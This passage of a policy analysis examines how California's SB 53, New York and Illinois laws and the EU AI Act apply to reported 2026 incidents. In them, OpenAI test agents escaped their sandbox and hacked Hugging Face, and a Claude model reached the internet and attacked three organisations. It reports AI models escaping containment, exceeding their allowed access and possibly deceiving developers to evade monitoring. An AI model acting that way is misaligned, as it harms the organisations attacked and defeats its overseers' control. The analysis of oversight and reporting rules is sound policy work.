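OpenAI may have always meant the rule this way. But when a company writes an ambiguous rule and then adopts the reading that permits a release, outsiders can't tell whether the rule ever constrained it. Under SB 53, a court could answer that question, which is an improvement on the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024. The law's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so a company might not be protected even if it misread its own rule honestly.

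Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. As of early December 2026, the state had announced no penalties under SB 53, including over this accusation or the Midas Project's later one about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. There is therefore no ruling on how closely a company must follow its own framework.

### How the agent incidents became public

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face revealed that an attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability internally, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

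The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, was also the first to announce the incident. OpenAI chose to identify itself, but it might have struggled to stay silent for long while Hugging Face was investigating.

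That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The public account appears to have come from Anthropic itself, which makes it better evidence of voluntary candour than OpenAI's announcement.

KQED noted in July that these were the only two frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incident, may have had one and not disclosed it, or may not have noticed one. Not noticing is a real possibility, since OpenAI learned what its own agents had done from the company they attacked. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never discover one it would have to report.

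### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
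- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports that anyone was hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack can also count as a catastrophe under the law, but nothing suggests that this one caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

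The fourth kind comes closest because it requires no injury. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED wrote that it does. It is harder to determine whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only got past its controls, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

The other definitions leave gaps too. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition that includes theft causing property damage, so an employee could warn officials about an incident that the company did not have to report.

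New York's and Illinois's laws would probably have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because their shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong, though unfinished. By September he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said the state should amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

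SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, where the breach exposed the problem.

### What California learned by subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

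Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The figure of 80 is the closest thing the public has to incident data, and it came from an investigation rather than from SB 53. Like the federal crash totals, it can't be converted to a rate, because the public does not know how many tests OpenAI ran. Readers also need to know what counted as losing control, because an agent that opens a forbidden file and one that attacks a foreign government's database might each count as one incident.

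OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also complained that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

OpenAI has a point about incentives, because regulators can most easily pursue companies whose incidents are public. A rival that found a similar breach in its own logs might decide it was safer to say nothing. But widening the duty to report, so that silence also carries a legal risk, would be a better response than leaving known incidents uninvestigated.

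The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but under general consumer law the state probably doesn't have to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The state is also asking for a court order to stop the practices, which could matter more to OpenAI than the money.

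### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given it documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

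On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission had not fined either company or found that either had broken the law.

A fine may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, a question Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

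An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another possible argument, that the incidents revealed a failure to assess risks during internal research.

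Scannell's reading fits the text better for an unreleased model, because a company that loses control of a model has not put it on the market in any ordinary sense. The Commission's position would be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 in June and released it in July. If it was already on the EU market when the attack happened, OpenAI had duties to assess and reduce the model's risks, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed whenever the company ran an internal test. OpenAI might still reply that the attack came before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

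The answer also determines whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach in Europe. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is hurt. If the Act applied, the Hugging Face attack probably qualified. If the exemption covers escapes during testing, the Act would not have required a report, despite the EU's broader definition of an incident.

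According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers have warned that many incidents may be going unreported. A wide exemption would exclude some of the most capable models from the reporting system while developers are still learning what those models can do.

### Objections to the laws

The industry's lawyers have focused on cost and complexity. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A developer that discovers a serious incident in 2027 may have to report it separately in California, New York and Illinois. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of oversight.

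But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. A company could write one framework for all three states and follow the 72-hour deadline in each. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one exists. The largest new burden is probably Illinois's annual audit, which applies only to large developers and does not start until 2028.

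The more serious objection is that companies write the frameworks that the laws bind them to. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less or to be vague. Supporters can reply that a weak framework is at least public, and that California requires a company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed, but the company can still do so openly. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which should catch a developer that ignores its framework. But an auditor could also certify that a company had followed a poor one.

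Critics can also object that the most important reports are secret. California exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed security flaw, but a much weaker reason to hide, a year later, which company had the incident and how serious it was. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes individual crash reports with the company's name and lets companies claim confidentiality for particular fields.

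Outsiders will instead get annual totals. California's first report is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain anonymised and combined information. New York's are due from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). There will be no official incident figures under any of the state laws before California's report. A total of zero in that report would be weak evidence of how safely companies tested their models in 2026, because the state has already decided that the Hugging Face breach did not count.

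Secrecy matters less if officials act on what they receive. California officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack, although the state is only required to review reports from developers. OpenAI says it notified the organisations its agents affected, but SB 53 does not require the developer or the state to warn an organisation that a model has broken into its systems.
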